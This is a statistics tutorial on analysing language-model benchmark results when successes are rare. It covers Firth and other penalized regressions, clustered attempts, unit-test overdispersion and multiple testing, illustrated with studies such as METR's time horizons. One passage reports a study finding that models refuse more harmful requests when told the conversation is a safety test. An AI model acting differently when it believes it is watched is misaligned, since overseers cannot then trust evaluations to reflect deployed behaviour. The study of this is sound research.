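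Heinze and Schemper (2002) brought Firth's method into wide use for separated data with *A solution to the problem of separation in logistic regression*, which demonstrates it on two cancer studies. They found that penalized likelihood-ratio tests and profile intervals are often preferable to Wald tests and intervals. In the invented table, for example, the Wald interval fits poorly because it is symmetric on the log scale, while the penalized likelihood falls much more slowly towards large odds ratios than towards small ones. Kosmidis and Firth (2018) later proved, in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, that the penalty gives finite estimates in logistic regression and draws the predicted probabilities closer together.

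Firth's method can give finite estimates that are meaningless. Suppose a model attempts 20 short tasks and 80 long ones and solves none of them. The method gives an odds ratio of (0.5 × 80.5)/(20.5 × 0.5), or 3.9, in favour of short tasks. This number comes entirely from the group sizes. An analyst who fits Firth regressions in a script still needs to check each model's counts, because the output won't contain the huge coefficients that might have signalled a problem.

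### Predicted probabilities move towards one half

The four halves that Firth's method adds have a success rate of 50%, so they raise the predicted probabilities when successes are rare. In the invented table, the method predicts success on 10.8% of short tasks and 1.0% of long ones, an average of 5.9%, although the language model solved only 5% of the tasks.

In a regression with several predictors, Firth's method in effect adds two copies of every task, one marked as a success and one as a failure, with weights that depend on the task's influence on the fit. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016) show in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* that the copies always add up to half a success and half a failure per coefficient, counting the intercept. With 12 successes in 200 tasks and four predictors, the penalty adds 2.5 successes and 2.5 failures. The average prediction rises from 6%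 to roughly 14.5/205, or 7.1%.

Puhr and colleagues propose two repairs:

- **FLIC** (Firth's logistic regression with intercept correction) keeps the slopes from Firth's method and re-estimates only the intercept by maximum likelihood. The average prediction then equals the observed success rate, and the odds ratios stay the same.
- **FLAC** (Firth's logistic regression with added covariate) keeps the weighted copies but adds a predictor that marks them as copies. An ordinary regression on the enlarged data then attributes the copies' high success rate to this marker. The odds ratios change too.

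Their small example has 5 events among 100 people without a risk factor and 1 event among 5 people with it. The odds ratios in the table are calculated from the predictions.

| Method | Predicted risk without the factor | Predicted risk with the factor | Average prediction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.00% | 20.0% | 5.71% | 4.8 |
| Firth | 5.44% | 25.0% | 6.38% | 5.8 |
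| FLIC | 4.86% | 22.8% | 5.71% | 5.8 |
| FLAC | 5.16% | 16.8% | 5.71% | 3.7 |

Firth's method moves the odds ratio further from 1 here because an extra half success raises the predicted risk much more in a group of 5 than in a group of 100. The method corrects an estimated bias, which can go in either direction.

Puhr and colleagues also ran 45 simulated scenarios with ten predictors and 1,000 datasets each. Firth's method overstated the event rate by up to 19.4%. The root mean squared error of individual predictions was up to 16.2% lower with FLIC and up to 23.4% lower with FLAC. King and Zeng's recommended adjustment to predicted probabilities did worse than Firth's method alone because it exactly doubles the bias in the average prediction.

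These scenarios all had more than 20 expected events, and separation occurred in at most 4 of 1,000 datasets, so the results are weak evidence about a model with five successes. A researcher who only wants an odds ratio does not need FLIC, but anyone who reports a predicted success rate from a Firth regression should use one of the repairs.

### Cauchy, log-F and ridge

Other penalties apply directly to the slopes and only weakly, or not at all, to the intercept. Each implies a different range of plausible odds ratios.

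A **Cauchy prior** is a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails, so it allows for an occasional huge effect. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) recommend one with centre 0 and scale 2.5 in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*. The analyst first rescales every predictor that is not yes/no to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. In the simplest case, this prior is a longer-tailed version of the one implied by adding half a success and half a failure to the data. It predicted held-out data better than existing versions of normal and Laplace priors on a collection of datasets.

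When the data are separated, the Cauchy prior's heavy tails can leave the slope without a posterior mean, even though a most probable slope exists. Software that estimates the mean by averaging simulated slopes may then fail to converge. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) shows when the mean exists.

A **log-F(1,1) prior** multiplies the likelihood by exp(b/2)/(1 + exp(b)) for each slope b. It puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 1/648 and 648. Greenland and Mansournia proposed it in 2015 as a better default than Firth's method or Cauchy priors. An analyst can apply it by adding a few artificial rows to the data.

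A **ridge penalty** subtracts a multiple of b² from the log likelihood, which is equivalent to a normal prior on b centred on zero. The analyst has to choose the penalty's strength, usually by estimating how well different strengths would predict new data. A prior with a standard deviation of 2.5 puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 1/134 and 134, and reducing the standard deviation to 1 narrows that range to between 1/7 and 7.

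The next table shows the results of applying each penalty to the same five successes. The estimates are the most probable values, and the p-values come from comparing the penalized fits with and without length.

| Invented example: 5 of 50 against 0 of 50 | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | infinite | 0.007 |
| Weakened Firth (adds 0.1 to each count) | 57 | 0.011 |
| Cauchy, scale 10 | 53 | 0.011 |
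| FLAC | 17 | 0.018 |
| Normal, standard deviation 2.5 | 12.5 | 0.021 |
| Firth | 12.2 | 0.023 |
| log-F(1,1) | 11.8 | 0.025 |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 11.7 | 0.027 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 3.3 | 0.087 |

The odds ratio ranges from 3.3 to infinity, and the last prior makes the result non-significant. The choice of penalty matters little with 100 successes and 100 failures. The stronger model in the first section solved 60 of 100 short tasks and 40 of 100 long ones, and the same penalties all give odds ratios between 2.1 and 2.25 for it.

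Four of the methods give similar odds ratios for the weaker model, between 11.7 and 12.5. These defaults agree because they add similar amounts of information, about half a success where the model had none, so their agreement does not show that the estimate is robust. The weakened version of Firth's method, which Elgmati and colleagues suggested as a compromise between accurate predictions and stable estimates, adds a fifth as much information and gives an odds ratio nearly five times as large. A useful sensitivity check therefore needs priors of clearly different strengths.

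The strength of a prior also depends on the dataset. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior--likelihood discordance* (2014) estimates that the Cauchy prior with scale 2.5 was worth about two to six observations in a lupus dataset with 55 cases, or no more than 10% of the information in the data. The prior can reasonably be called weak there, but even a weak prior determines the estimate when a group has no successes.

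The strongest penalty in the table is easy to apply by accident, because logistic regression in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, applies this ridge penalty unless the user turns it off.

The effect of a penalty or prior also depends on the predictors' units, except with Firth's method and its two variants. If a researcher measures task length in hours instead of minutes, the slope becomes 60 times as large, and a ridge penalty of the same nominal strength penalizes it 3,600 times as heavily. Researchers therefore need to report how they scaled each predictor and which prior they used.

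### Sixteen complications

Puhr and colleagues compare the methods on data from 440 heart operations, 16 of which led to complications at the site where surgeons accessed the blood vessels. There were 8 complications in 90 operations with conventional surgical access and 8 in 350 with a newer closure device. The regressions also included four patient characteristics, so there were 3.2 complications per predictor.

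| Method | Odds ratio, conventional access against device | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.66 | 1.89 to 16.95 |
| Firth | 5.38 | 1.88 to 15.97 |
| log-F(1,1) | 4.99 | 1.73 to 14.91 |
| FLAC | 4.93 | 1.73 to 14.47 |
| Cauchy | 4.88 | 2.81 to 8.48 |
| Ridge | 3.10 | 2.07 to 4.64 |

Conventional access had more complications under every method. The results for the other characteristics differed between methods, and some were significant only with the Cauchy prior or the ridge penalty. For a standard score of surgical risk, for example, the Cauchy and Firth estimates were nearly identical (1.34 and 1.37), but the Cauchy interval was 1.23 to 1.45 and the Firth interval was 0.89 to 1.98.

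The Cauchy intervals are almost certainly too narrow. The interval for type of access implies a standard error of 0.28, but with 16 complications, the standard error cannot be below 2/√16, or 0.5. A Cauchy prior with scale 2.5 adds far too little information to explain the difference.

Ridge regression's intervals are also unreliable, although it had the lowest error for individual predictions in 44 of the 45 simulated scenarios. Its 95% intervals contained the true value up to 99.7% of the time when there were no effects, and too rarely when effects were moderate or large. Pulling an estimate towards zero makes it less variable but biased, and an ordinary interval reflects only the lower variability. Ridge can even exaggerate the effect of an irrelevant predictor that is correlated with a strong one. Puhr and colleagues recommend ridge only when researchers do not need tests or intervals.

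Firth's method with profile intervals is a sensible default for a study of task features, where the interval usually matters most. It requires no choice of penalty strength or scaling, and its intervals had close to the right coverage in these simulations.

### Firth's method with 45 coefficients

*Please Reach Out* uses this approach to study when models refer people in distress to professional help. Its 840 prompts describe 42 symptoms of depression or anxiety at four levels of severity, with five wordings of each. A separate regression for each of eight models relates referral to severity and symptom. At the lowest severity, which describes no symptom, some models never made a referral of a given kind, so maximum likelihood would have given infinite coefficients.

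The study uses penalized likelihood-ratio tests and 95% profile intervals, as Heinze and Schemper recommend, and adjusts its p-values for testing eight models. Going from no symptom to a mild one had a significant effect on referrals of any kind for every model. Further increases in severity had significant effects only for some models.

Each regression has 45 coefficients, 41 of them for differences between symptoms, so the penalty adds the equivalent of 22.5 referrals and 22.5 non-referrals. This is harmless for a model that makes hundreds of referrals, but four of the eight models rarely suggested a helpline. Suppose one of them did so for 20 of the 840 prompts. The penalty would add more referrals than the model made and roughly double the average predicted rate, from 2.4% to 4.8%.

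The four models that rarely suggested helplines also rarely showed a significant effect of severity on helpline referrals. Severity may not affect their referrals, or they may have made too few referrals for an effect to show. Firth's method makes the coefficients finite in both cases but does not show which explanation is correct. Using one coefficient for severity and one for physical versus emotional symptoms would greatly reduce the number of coefficients and so weaken the penalty.

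### Models that solved everything or nothing

A prior can also produce a precise-looking score for a model with a perfect record. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on mechanics problems, including a hard set of 25. They summarized the hard-set results with a logistic regression that gives each problem a difficulty and each model an ability, with a normal prior on the abilities (mean 0, standard deviation 2.5).

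| Model | Solved | Estimated ability (log odds) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra | 25 of 25 | +3.89 | 1.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 25 | +0.03 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 25 | −3.98 | 1.16 |

Without the prior, the abilities in the first row would be plus infinity and those in the last row minus infinity. A simplified version of the calculation, which ignores differences in difficulty, shows how much the prior matters. For a model that solves all 25 problems, it balances the expected number of failures against the pull of the prior:

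25(1 − p) = ability/2.5²

The solution is an ability of 3.7 with a standard error of 1.16, close to the published values, and it corresponds to a predicted success rate of 98%. With the same 25 successes, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 would give an ability of 2.3 and a predicted rate of 91%, and a prior with a standard deviation of 5 would give 4.9 and 99%.

The standard error does not reflect this dependence on the prior. The interval 3.89 ± 1.96 × 1.16 runs from 1.6 to 6.2, but only the prior limits its upper end, because 25 successes in 25 attempts are compatible with any higher ability. The prior supplies about 22% of the information behind the estimates of +3.89 and −3.98, but only about 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, which had plenty of both successes and failures.

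Yang and Wang use the regression only to describe how far apart the models are. They compare the models with exact paired tests and also report the counts. This is a reasonable use of a prior, as long as readers do not treat +3.89 as a measurement of how much better the top models are than the others.

### The penalty in METR's time horizons

METR's time-horizon regression is a case where a penalty affected widely cited results. With t for the human time and h for a model's 50% time horizon, the equation is

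log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

Success falls faster with task length when the slope β is larger. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the human time at which the predicted success rate is 80%, which equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR gives less weight to tasks from large families so that a group of similar tasks does not dominate the fit.

The regression was meant to use maximum likelihood, but until 3 March 2026 it also included a ridge penalty on β, which METR called a mistake in a later note. The objective was the weighted log likelihood multiplied by C = 10, minus β². The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

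A flatter curve lengthens the horizons of strong models because they succeed on most tasks, so their 50% point lies near the long end of the range of task lengths. Suppose the data fix a model's success rate at 80% for two-hour tasks. The curve then reaches 50% at 2 × 4 = 8 hours with a slope of 1, and at 2 × 4^(1/0.9) ≈ 9.3 hours with a slope of 0.9.

For a weak model, the penalty shortens the 50% horizon instead of lengthening it. If the data keep the model's estimated success rate on one-minute tasks at 20%, the same change in slope reduces its 50% horizon from 15 seconds to 13. The penalty therefore exaggerated the differences between weak and strong models. It also generally lowered the 80% horizons.

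Kwa and colleagues had reported that their fitted trend was not sensitive to this kind of penalty. That finding and the later one can both be right, because the first concerned the growth of time horizons across models released up to early 2025, while the later correction mattered most for individual models that had begun to run out of difficult tasks.

A ridge penalty was also poorly suited to the question. It pulls β towards zero, the value at which task length makes no difference, even though longer tasks are clearly harder for these models. METR says that pulling the slopes towards zero was not well motivated, and that pulling them towards their average across models could make more sense. Its code still contains the penalty, but with C = 100,000, which makes it too weak to matter.

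Even without the penalty, the estimates for strong models were not robust. METR calculated that if Claude Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance would be strictly better, because the curve could then be steeper. Its 80% horizon would almost double, to more than two hours. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore change the estimated horizon by more than the penalty did. The 95% intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction, are wider than either change.

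## Do repeated attempts and many unit tests add evidence?

When a model solves few tasks, a researcher can easily collect more successes by running it several times on each task or by counting every unit test that a program passes. Neither method adds tasks, and a researcher can learn how a feature such as length affects success only by comparing different tasks.

The invented table with 5 successes on short tasks and none on long ones was for 100 tasks with one attempt each. Suppose instead that the model made five attempts at each of 10 short and 10 long tasks, and all five successes came from the same short task. The likelihood-ratio test still gives p = 0.007, because it treats the 100 results as independent. Counted by task, the model solved 1 of 10 short tasks and 0 of 10 long ones. If length has no effect, a single solved task is equally likely to be short or long, so Fisher's exact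 test gives p = 1.

### The design effect

Attempts at the same task tend to have similar results, which statisticians call clustering. Let r be the correlation between two attempts at the same task. It is 1 if the model always passes or always fails each task, and 0 if one result is no help in predicting the next. If each of m attempts has variance v, their average has variance

(mv + m(m − 1)rv)/m² = (v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

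The term mv comes from the variances of the individual attempts, and the other term comes from the covariances between them. If the attempts were independent, their mean would have variance v/m. Clustering multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, a factor called the design effect.

With five attempts per task and a correlation of 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8. Fifteen tasks then give 75 attempts, but these carry only as much information as about 20 independent attempts (75/3.8).

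| 15 tasks: correlation between attempts | 1 attempt each | 5 attempts each | 20 attempts each | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 54 | 103 | 150 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 34 | 45 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 20 | 21 | 21 |

The effective number of successes shrinks by the same factor. With a design effect of 3.8, ten successes provide as much information as 2.6 independent ones, and the 95% interval for a yes/no feature extends at least a factor of 11 above and below the estimate, instead of 3.5. In a regression, r is the correlation that remains after accounting for the features, so it is usually lower than the raw correlation.

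Raw correlations can be high. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their models 64 times per question on two benchmarks for AI agents. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information. Neither is a coding benchmark, but 0.7 is a realistic value.

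Even the lowest of these correlations matters with 64 attempts per question. GPT-4o succeeded in 6.6% of its attempts at GAIA's 26 hardest questions, or about 110 of 1,664. At a correlation of 0.304, the design effect is 20, so the data carry about as much information as 83 independent attempts with five or six successes. One of the formulas that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend treats all attempts as independent and would give the success rate a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.7 when the design effect is included.

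### Hundreds of unit tests, one program

In their study of contamination, Roberts and colleagues generated one program per Codeforces task but treated each unit test as a separate trial. A program that passed 12 of 40 tests counted as 12 successes and 28 failures, and some tasks had more than 500 tests. They chose this measure because it is more detailed than a single pass or fail, and it does distinguish a nearly correct program from a useless one. But all the tests of a task run the same program, so one bug can make hundreds of them fail.

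The extra tests appeared to make the estimate much more precise, although the regressions with and without them used the same 6,693 tasks, with one program each. Using only the public tests, which are the examples in the task description, GPT-4's odds ratio for GitHub presence before the training cutoff was 1.043, with an interval of 1.024 to 1.063. The main regression, which used all tests, gave almost the same odds ratio, with an interval of 1.038 to 1.050. This second interval is less than a third as wide on the log scale, which would normally take about ten times as much data.

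The log likelihood is a further sign that the intervals are too narrow. For GPT-4 before the cutoff, it was −61,571.75, or about −9.2 per task. The regression uses the binomial distribution, which assumes that a program's tests pass or fail independently once the pass rate is known. For a program with 40 tests and a predicted pass rate of 40%, the log probability of exactly 16 passes is about −2. The log probability is about −20 if the program crashes and fails every test, and about −37 if the program is correct and passes every test.

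An average of −9.2 is very low. A program with 500 tests can pass any number from 0 to 500, and a guess that gave all 501 possibilities the same probability would score −log(501), or −6.2. With fewer tests, the guess would score even better. It would need about 9,900 tests per task to score as badly as the regression. The likely reason is that many programs pass far more or far fewer tests than the regression predicts, a problem known as overdispersion. (This assumes that the published figure is based on the probability of the *number* of passed tests, as in R's standard function. A log likelihood for one particular sequence of passes and failures would be lower and would not support this comparison.)

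An analyst can measure the extra variation by estimating the dispersion. For each task, the analyst squares the difference between the observed and predicted numbers of passed tests and divides the result by the binomial variance, np(1 − p), where n is the number of tests and p is the predicted probability of passing each one. In the example with 40 tests, this gives 16²/9.6 = 27 if every test fails and 24²/9.6 = 60 if every test passes. The dispersion is the sum of these values across tasks, divided by the number of tasks minus the number of coefficients. It should be close to 1 if the binomial assumption holds. The analyst then multiplies the standard errors by the square root of the dispersion.

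The calculation needs the number of tests, the number passed and the predicted pass rate for every task. The regression tables contain none of these, but Roberts and colleagues released their raw results, so other researchers could do the calculation.

The tables do show how much dispersion would make the results non-significant. GPT-4's association before the cutoff would remain significant up to a dispersion of about 56. The contamination argument also needs the association to have changed at the cutoff, and that change would become non-significant with a dispersion of about 8 on both sides, which twenty tests per task with a correlation of 0.4 would be enough to produce. On the public tests alone, the intervals before and after the cutoff overlap, and a dispersion of only 1.3 would make the change non-significant. The dispersion may have been lower after the cutoff, where the log likelihood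 averaged −2.4 per task, so GPT-4's result could well remain significant after a correction, but the published standard errors are too small to establish that it does.

### Scoring each task once

The simplest remedy is to give each task a single result. For Codeforces, that means counting a program as a success only if it passes every test. Exact tests and Firth's method then work as described earlier, provided the tasks are independent.

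When a model attempts a task several times, the analyst has to choose what counts as solving it, and that choice changes what the result measures. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a task. If only the first attempt counts, it has a 20% chance of solving the task. If it gets five attempts, its chance is 67% when one success is enough and 26% when two are required. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) requires at least two successes, to exclude lucky one-offs.

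Any such rule discards information, since a task solved twice and a task solved five times get the same score. An analyst can avoid this by using each task's success rate as its result and basing the standard error on how much the rates vary between tasks.

### Letting success rates vary between tasks

Another option is beta-binomial regression, which keeps every attempt but assumes that each task has its own success rate. These rates follow a beta distribution. The task's features determine the mean of that distribution, and one extra parameter controls its spread.

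METR tried this as an alternative way of estimating time horizons. It set the variance of the individual rates to 0.1 × p(1 − p), which is equivalent to assuming a correlation of 0.1 between attempts. A model typically makes eight attempts at each of METR's tasks, so the design effect is 1.7 and the eight attempts count as 4.7 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, they would count as only 1.4. An analyst can estimate the correlation instead of choosing it, but three solved tasks provide very little data for this.

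Random intercepts use the same idea on the log-odds scale:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bx + u

Each task has its own u, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The slope now measures differences between tasks with the same u, so it is steeper than the slope for the average success rate. If u has a standard deviation of 3, an odds ratio of 4 in this regression corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2 for the average success rate.

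A random intercept is suitable for a feature of the task itself, such as length. If the feature varies between attempts at the same task, the model must also let the feature's effect vary between tasks. For example, in *MultiPL-E*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) translated Python benchmarks into 18 other programming languages, generated 200 programs for each problem in each language, and estimated how each language's success rate differed from Python's. For OpenAI's Codex on the translated HumanEval, they let both the intercept and the effect of the language vary between problems. The standard errors of the language effects were between 0.3 and 0.6.

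Another model, CodeGen, succeeded so rarely that the language effects, which varied by problem, became unstable, so Cassano and colleagues removed them and kept only the random intercepts. Most of the standard errors were then between 0.01 and 0.04. In that regression, a change of language shifts the log odds equally on every problem, so the 200 programs per problem count as far more evidence than they are. The random intercepts also did not prevent separation in Ruby, where CodeGen had almost no success and the estimated effect was −22.4 with a standard error of 140.

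### Correcting the standard errors

Cluster-robust standard errors leave the estimated coefficients unchanged. The software adds up the prediction errors within each task before it calculates the variance, so five unexpected failures on one task count as one large error instead of five small ones. The method needs no assumption about how success rates are distributed, but it needs many tasks because it estimates the variance from one total per task.

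MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, found that existing methods for linear regression can be untrustworthy when clusters are few or vary greatly in size. A jackknife, which refits the regression with each cluster left out in turn, can be much more reliable. So can improved versions of the wild cluster bootstrap, which simulates new data by randomly changing the signs of whole clusters' errors.

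*Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) tested methods for comparing changes over time in treated and untreated groups. With few clusters, the usual tests produced too many false positives, often far too many. They did especially badly when few clusters were treated, and even the jackknife could then produce substantially too many. A benchmark in which only three tasks have the feature of interest probably has the same problem, however many attempts the model makes. Having few solved tasks is likely to cause similar trouble, although neither paper studied logistic regression with rare successes.

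### Resampling whole tasks

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the existing one, with replacement, and refitting the regression to each. It can account for clustering only if it draws whole tasks. METR's roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks, so its bootstrap draws families, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task.

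Resampling only the attempts shows how much a score might vary if the same tasks were run again, but not how much it might vary on a new set of tasks. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics engineering tasks, reports Claude Sonnet 5.5's average score over three attempts per task. Resampling those attempts with the tasks held fixed gives a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326.

The bootstrap also works poorly when successes are concentrated in a few tasks. If all of a model's successes come from 3 of 200 independent tasks, about 5% of the resampled datasets contain none of those three tasks and give no estimate of the slope. Many others contain only one of them, so they are likely to be separated.

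### Comparing runs within the same task

McFadyen and colleagues wanted to know whether models benefit from feedback on their answers. Six models made ten runs at each task and could submit many answers per run. In five of the runs the software told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it did not. A run was a success if any answer was correct. For each benchmark, they fitted the regression

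log(p/(1 − p)) = a(task) + b₁·feedback + b₂·generation + b₃·feedback·generation

where generation orders the models from oldest to newest. Every task has its own intercept, a(task), called a fixed effect because the regression estimates it without assuming that the intercepts follow a distribution. The standard errors are cluster-robust by task.

On 100 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the odds ratio for feedback was 1.28 (95% interval 1.14 to 1.44), and the benefit was smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, the odds ratio was 0.97 (0.70 to 1.33). The FrontierMath regression had 720 runs but only 12 tasks, so its interval could easily be too narrow.

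Like the models without harmful actions in *Lumen-bench*, tasks that the models always or never solve get infinite intercepts and do not affect these odds ratios. When McFadyen and colleagues describe the regression, they do not say how they handled such tasks, but keeping or dropping them gives the same odds ratios.

The odds ratio therefore describes only the tasks with mixed results. Suppose feedback doubles the odds on 40 of 100 tasks, raising their success rate from 20% to 33%, and the models never solve the other 60. The average success rate over the benchmark then rises by 5 percentage points, compared with 13 on those 40 tasks. A weak model might have mixed results on only a handful of tasks, and the clustering correction would rely on those few.

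Fixed effects can also exaggerate a slope when each task has few runs. With one run per task in each of two conditions, maximum likelihood doubles the log odds ratio. Conditional logistic regression avoids this bias by holding the number of successes on each task fixed. With 60 runs per task, the bias is small.

This design also cannot estimate the effect of a task's length. Length is the same in all 60 runs, so its effect cannot be separated from the task's intercept.

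### When more attempts help

Extra attempts reduce the noise within a task, which helps when comparing models, prompts or other conditions on a given set of tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses repeated runs to separate real differences between configurations of an AI agent from random variation. The smaller the differences, the more runs are needed. On one task, a set of astronomy questions, almost all the runs relied on the same weaker component, so the configurations barely differed and the comparison needed far more runs.

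More attempts also help to estimate the effect of a task feature if results vary a lot from one attempt to the next. The variance of an average over n tasks with m attempts each is

(variance between tasks)/n + (variance within tasks)/(nm)

Extra attempts reduce only the second term. Once that is small, only new tasks can make the estimate much more precise. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 attempts in total and five times as much variance between tasks as within them. Making 4 attempts at each of 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than making 40 attempts at each of 10.

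The choice of tasks can greatly affect results even in a large benchmark. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated 50% time horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public tasks in machine-learning research. Running those tasks more often would measure its success on them more accurately, but finding out which estimate is more typical would require new long tasks.

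## What follows when only one model is significant?

Suppose a researcher fits the same regression to 15 models and finds that task length is significant for only one of them. Any of these explanations could be true:

- Length affects that model's success more than it affects the others'.
- Length affects none of the models, and one of the 15 tests gave a false positive.
- Length affects all the models about equally, but only one had enough successes for the test to detect it.

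A researcher can't tell from the p-values alone why only one model is significant. The researcher also needs to know how many tests were run, how many successes each model had, and whether the slopes differ by more than chance would explain.

### Fifteen tests and one small p-value

If length has no effect and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that m independent tests produce at least one false positive is

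1 − 0.95ᵐ

For 15 models this is 54%. If the researcher tests four features for each model, there are 60 tests and the chance is 95%.

The actual false-positive rate can be far from 5% when successes are few. In the earlier example with 50 short tasks, 50 long ones and a 5% success rate, it was 8.8% for the likelihood-ratio test and 0.7% for Fisher's exact test. Over 15 independent models, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 75% with the first test and 10% with the second.

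Results from models that attempt the same tasks aren't independent. If the benchmark's short tasks happen to be easy for some reason other than their length, several models will do better on them. False positives therefore tend to occur together, so two or three significant results among 15 models are weaker evidence than they would be if the results were independent.

Two corrections are common, and both start by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest. In the Holm correction, the researcher compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and counts only the earlier ones as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are related. In the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the researcher compares the p-value at rank k with 0.05k/m, finds the last one at or below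 its threshold, and counts it and all the smaller ones as significant. This limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%, provided the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

| Invented example: rank among 15 models | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
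| 3 | 0.009 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.0050 | 0.0200 |

The other nine Holm-adjusted p-values are above 0.05. Six models are significant without a correction, four with Benjamini-Hochberg and one with Holm. Holm suits a claim about one particular model, where a single false positive would be embarrassing. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for choosing models to study further.

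A weak model may have too few successes to pass the stricter thresholds. With 100 short and 100 long tasks, Fisher's test can give a p-value below 0.0033 only if the model has at least nine successes. The researcher can exclude models with five or fewer successes from m, because they can't produce a false positive, as long as the decision to exclude them depends only on their total number of successes. Every other test counts towards m, including tests of features that the final paper doesn't mention.

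In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models refuse more harmful requests when the prompt describes the conversation as a safety test. They used English and five Indian languages, which gave 24 combinations of model and language. Refusals rose in all 24, and the rise was significant in 23. With no true effect, about 1.2 significant results would be expected, so multiple testing cannot explain this pattern. For a broader comparison of five versions of the prompt, they applied the Holm correction to the 24 tests on harmful requests and separately to the 24 on harmless ones.

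### The same effect with 100 successes or with 16

Correcting for multiple testing reduces false positives but makes the third explanation more likely, because a stricter threshold is harder for models with few successes to pass. The next table compares the stronger model from the first section with a new weak one.

| Invented example | Short tasks solved (of 100) | Long tasks solved (of 100) | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Wald p |
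|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 60 | 40 | 2.25 | 1.28 to 3.96 | 0.005 |
| Weaker model | 11 | 5 | 2.35 | 0.78 to 7.03 | 0.13 |

The effect is significant only for the stronger model, although the weaker one has the larger odds ratio. If both had a true odds ratio of 2.25, the effect would be significant about 80% of the time for the stronger model and about 30% of the time for the weaker one. If the two models' results were independent, more than half of such studies would find a significant effect only for the stronger model.

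The same difficulty arises with very strong models, which have few failures. Garg and colleagues found that the safety-test note raised refusals less for Gemma-3-27B in Telugu and Kannada than in English. But without the note, the model already refused 91.5% of harmful requests in Telugu and 93.0% in Kannada, so the note could have produced new refusals on only about 17 and 14 of the 199 requests, respectively.

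### Comparing the models directly

*The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) states its main argument in its title. Even large changes in significance can come from small differences in the underlying effects, so the problem goes beyond the familiar complaint that p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 fall on different sides of an arbitrary line.

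Gelman (2005), in *The difference*, gives an example of two experiments with estimated effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is clearly significant and the second is not. Their difference is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. A later post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), applies the same calculation to two identical experiments with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, and finds that their estimates are also only 1.1 standard errors apart. Most readers would call the first result strong evidence and ignore the second.

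For two models with slopes b₁ and b₂, the Wald test of the difference is

z = (b₁ − b₂)/√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two estimates. If the models attempted different tasks, r is zero. If they attempted the same tasks, r is usually positive, because an unusually easy task helps both models, and a positive correlation makes the difference more precise. A researcher can allow for it by drawing whole tasks in a bootstrap and refitting both regressions to each sample. Another way is to put both models' results into one regression with a separate intercept and slope for each model, and to cluster the standard errors by task.

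In the invented example above, with r set to zero, the slopes differ by 0.04 with a standard error of 0.63. The test doesn't detect a difference, but it doesn't show that the effects are equal, because the weaker model's odds ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.6 times the stronger model's.

With 15 models there are 105 pairs, and the largest difference among them may look impressive by chance. It is therefore safer to test first whether the slopes vary at all, by comparing a regression in which each model has its own slope with one in which all models share a slope. A likelihood-ratio test works for this even when one model's slope is infinite, whereas the formula for z does not. However, the likelihood-ratio test's p-value is unreliable with very few successes.

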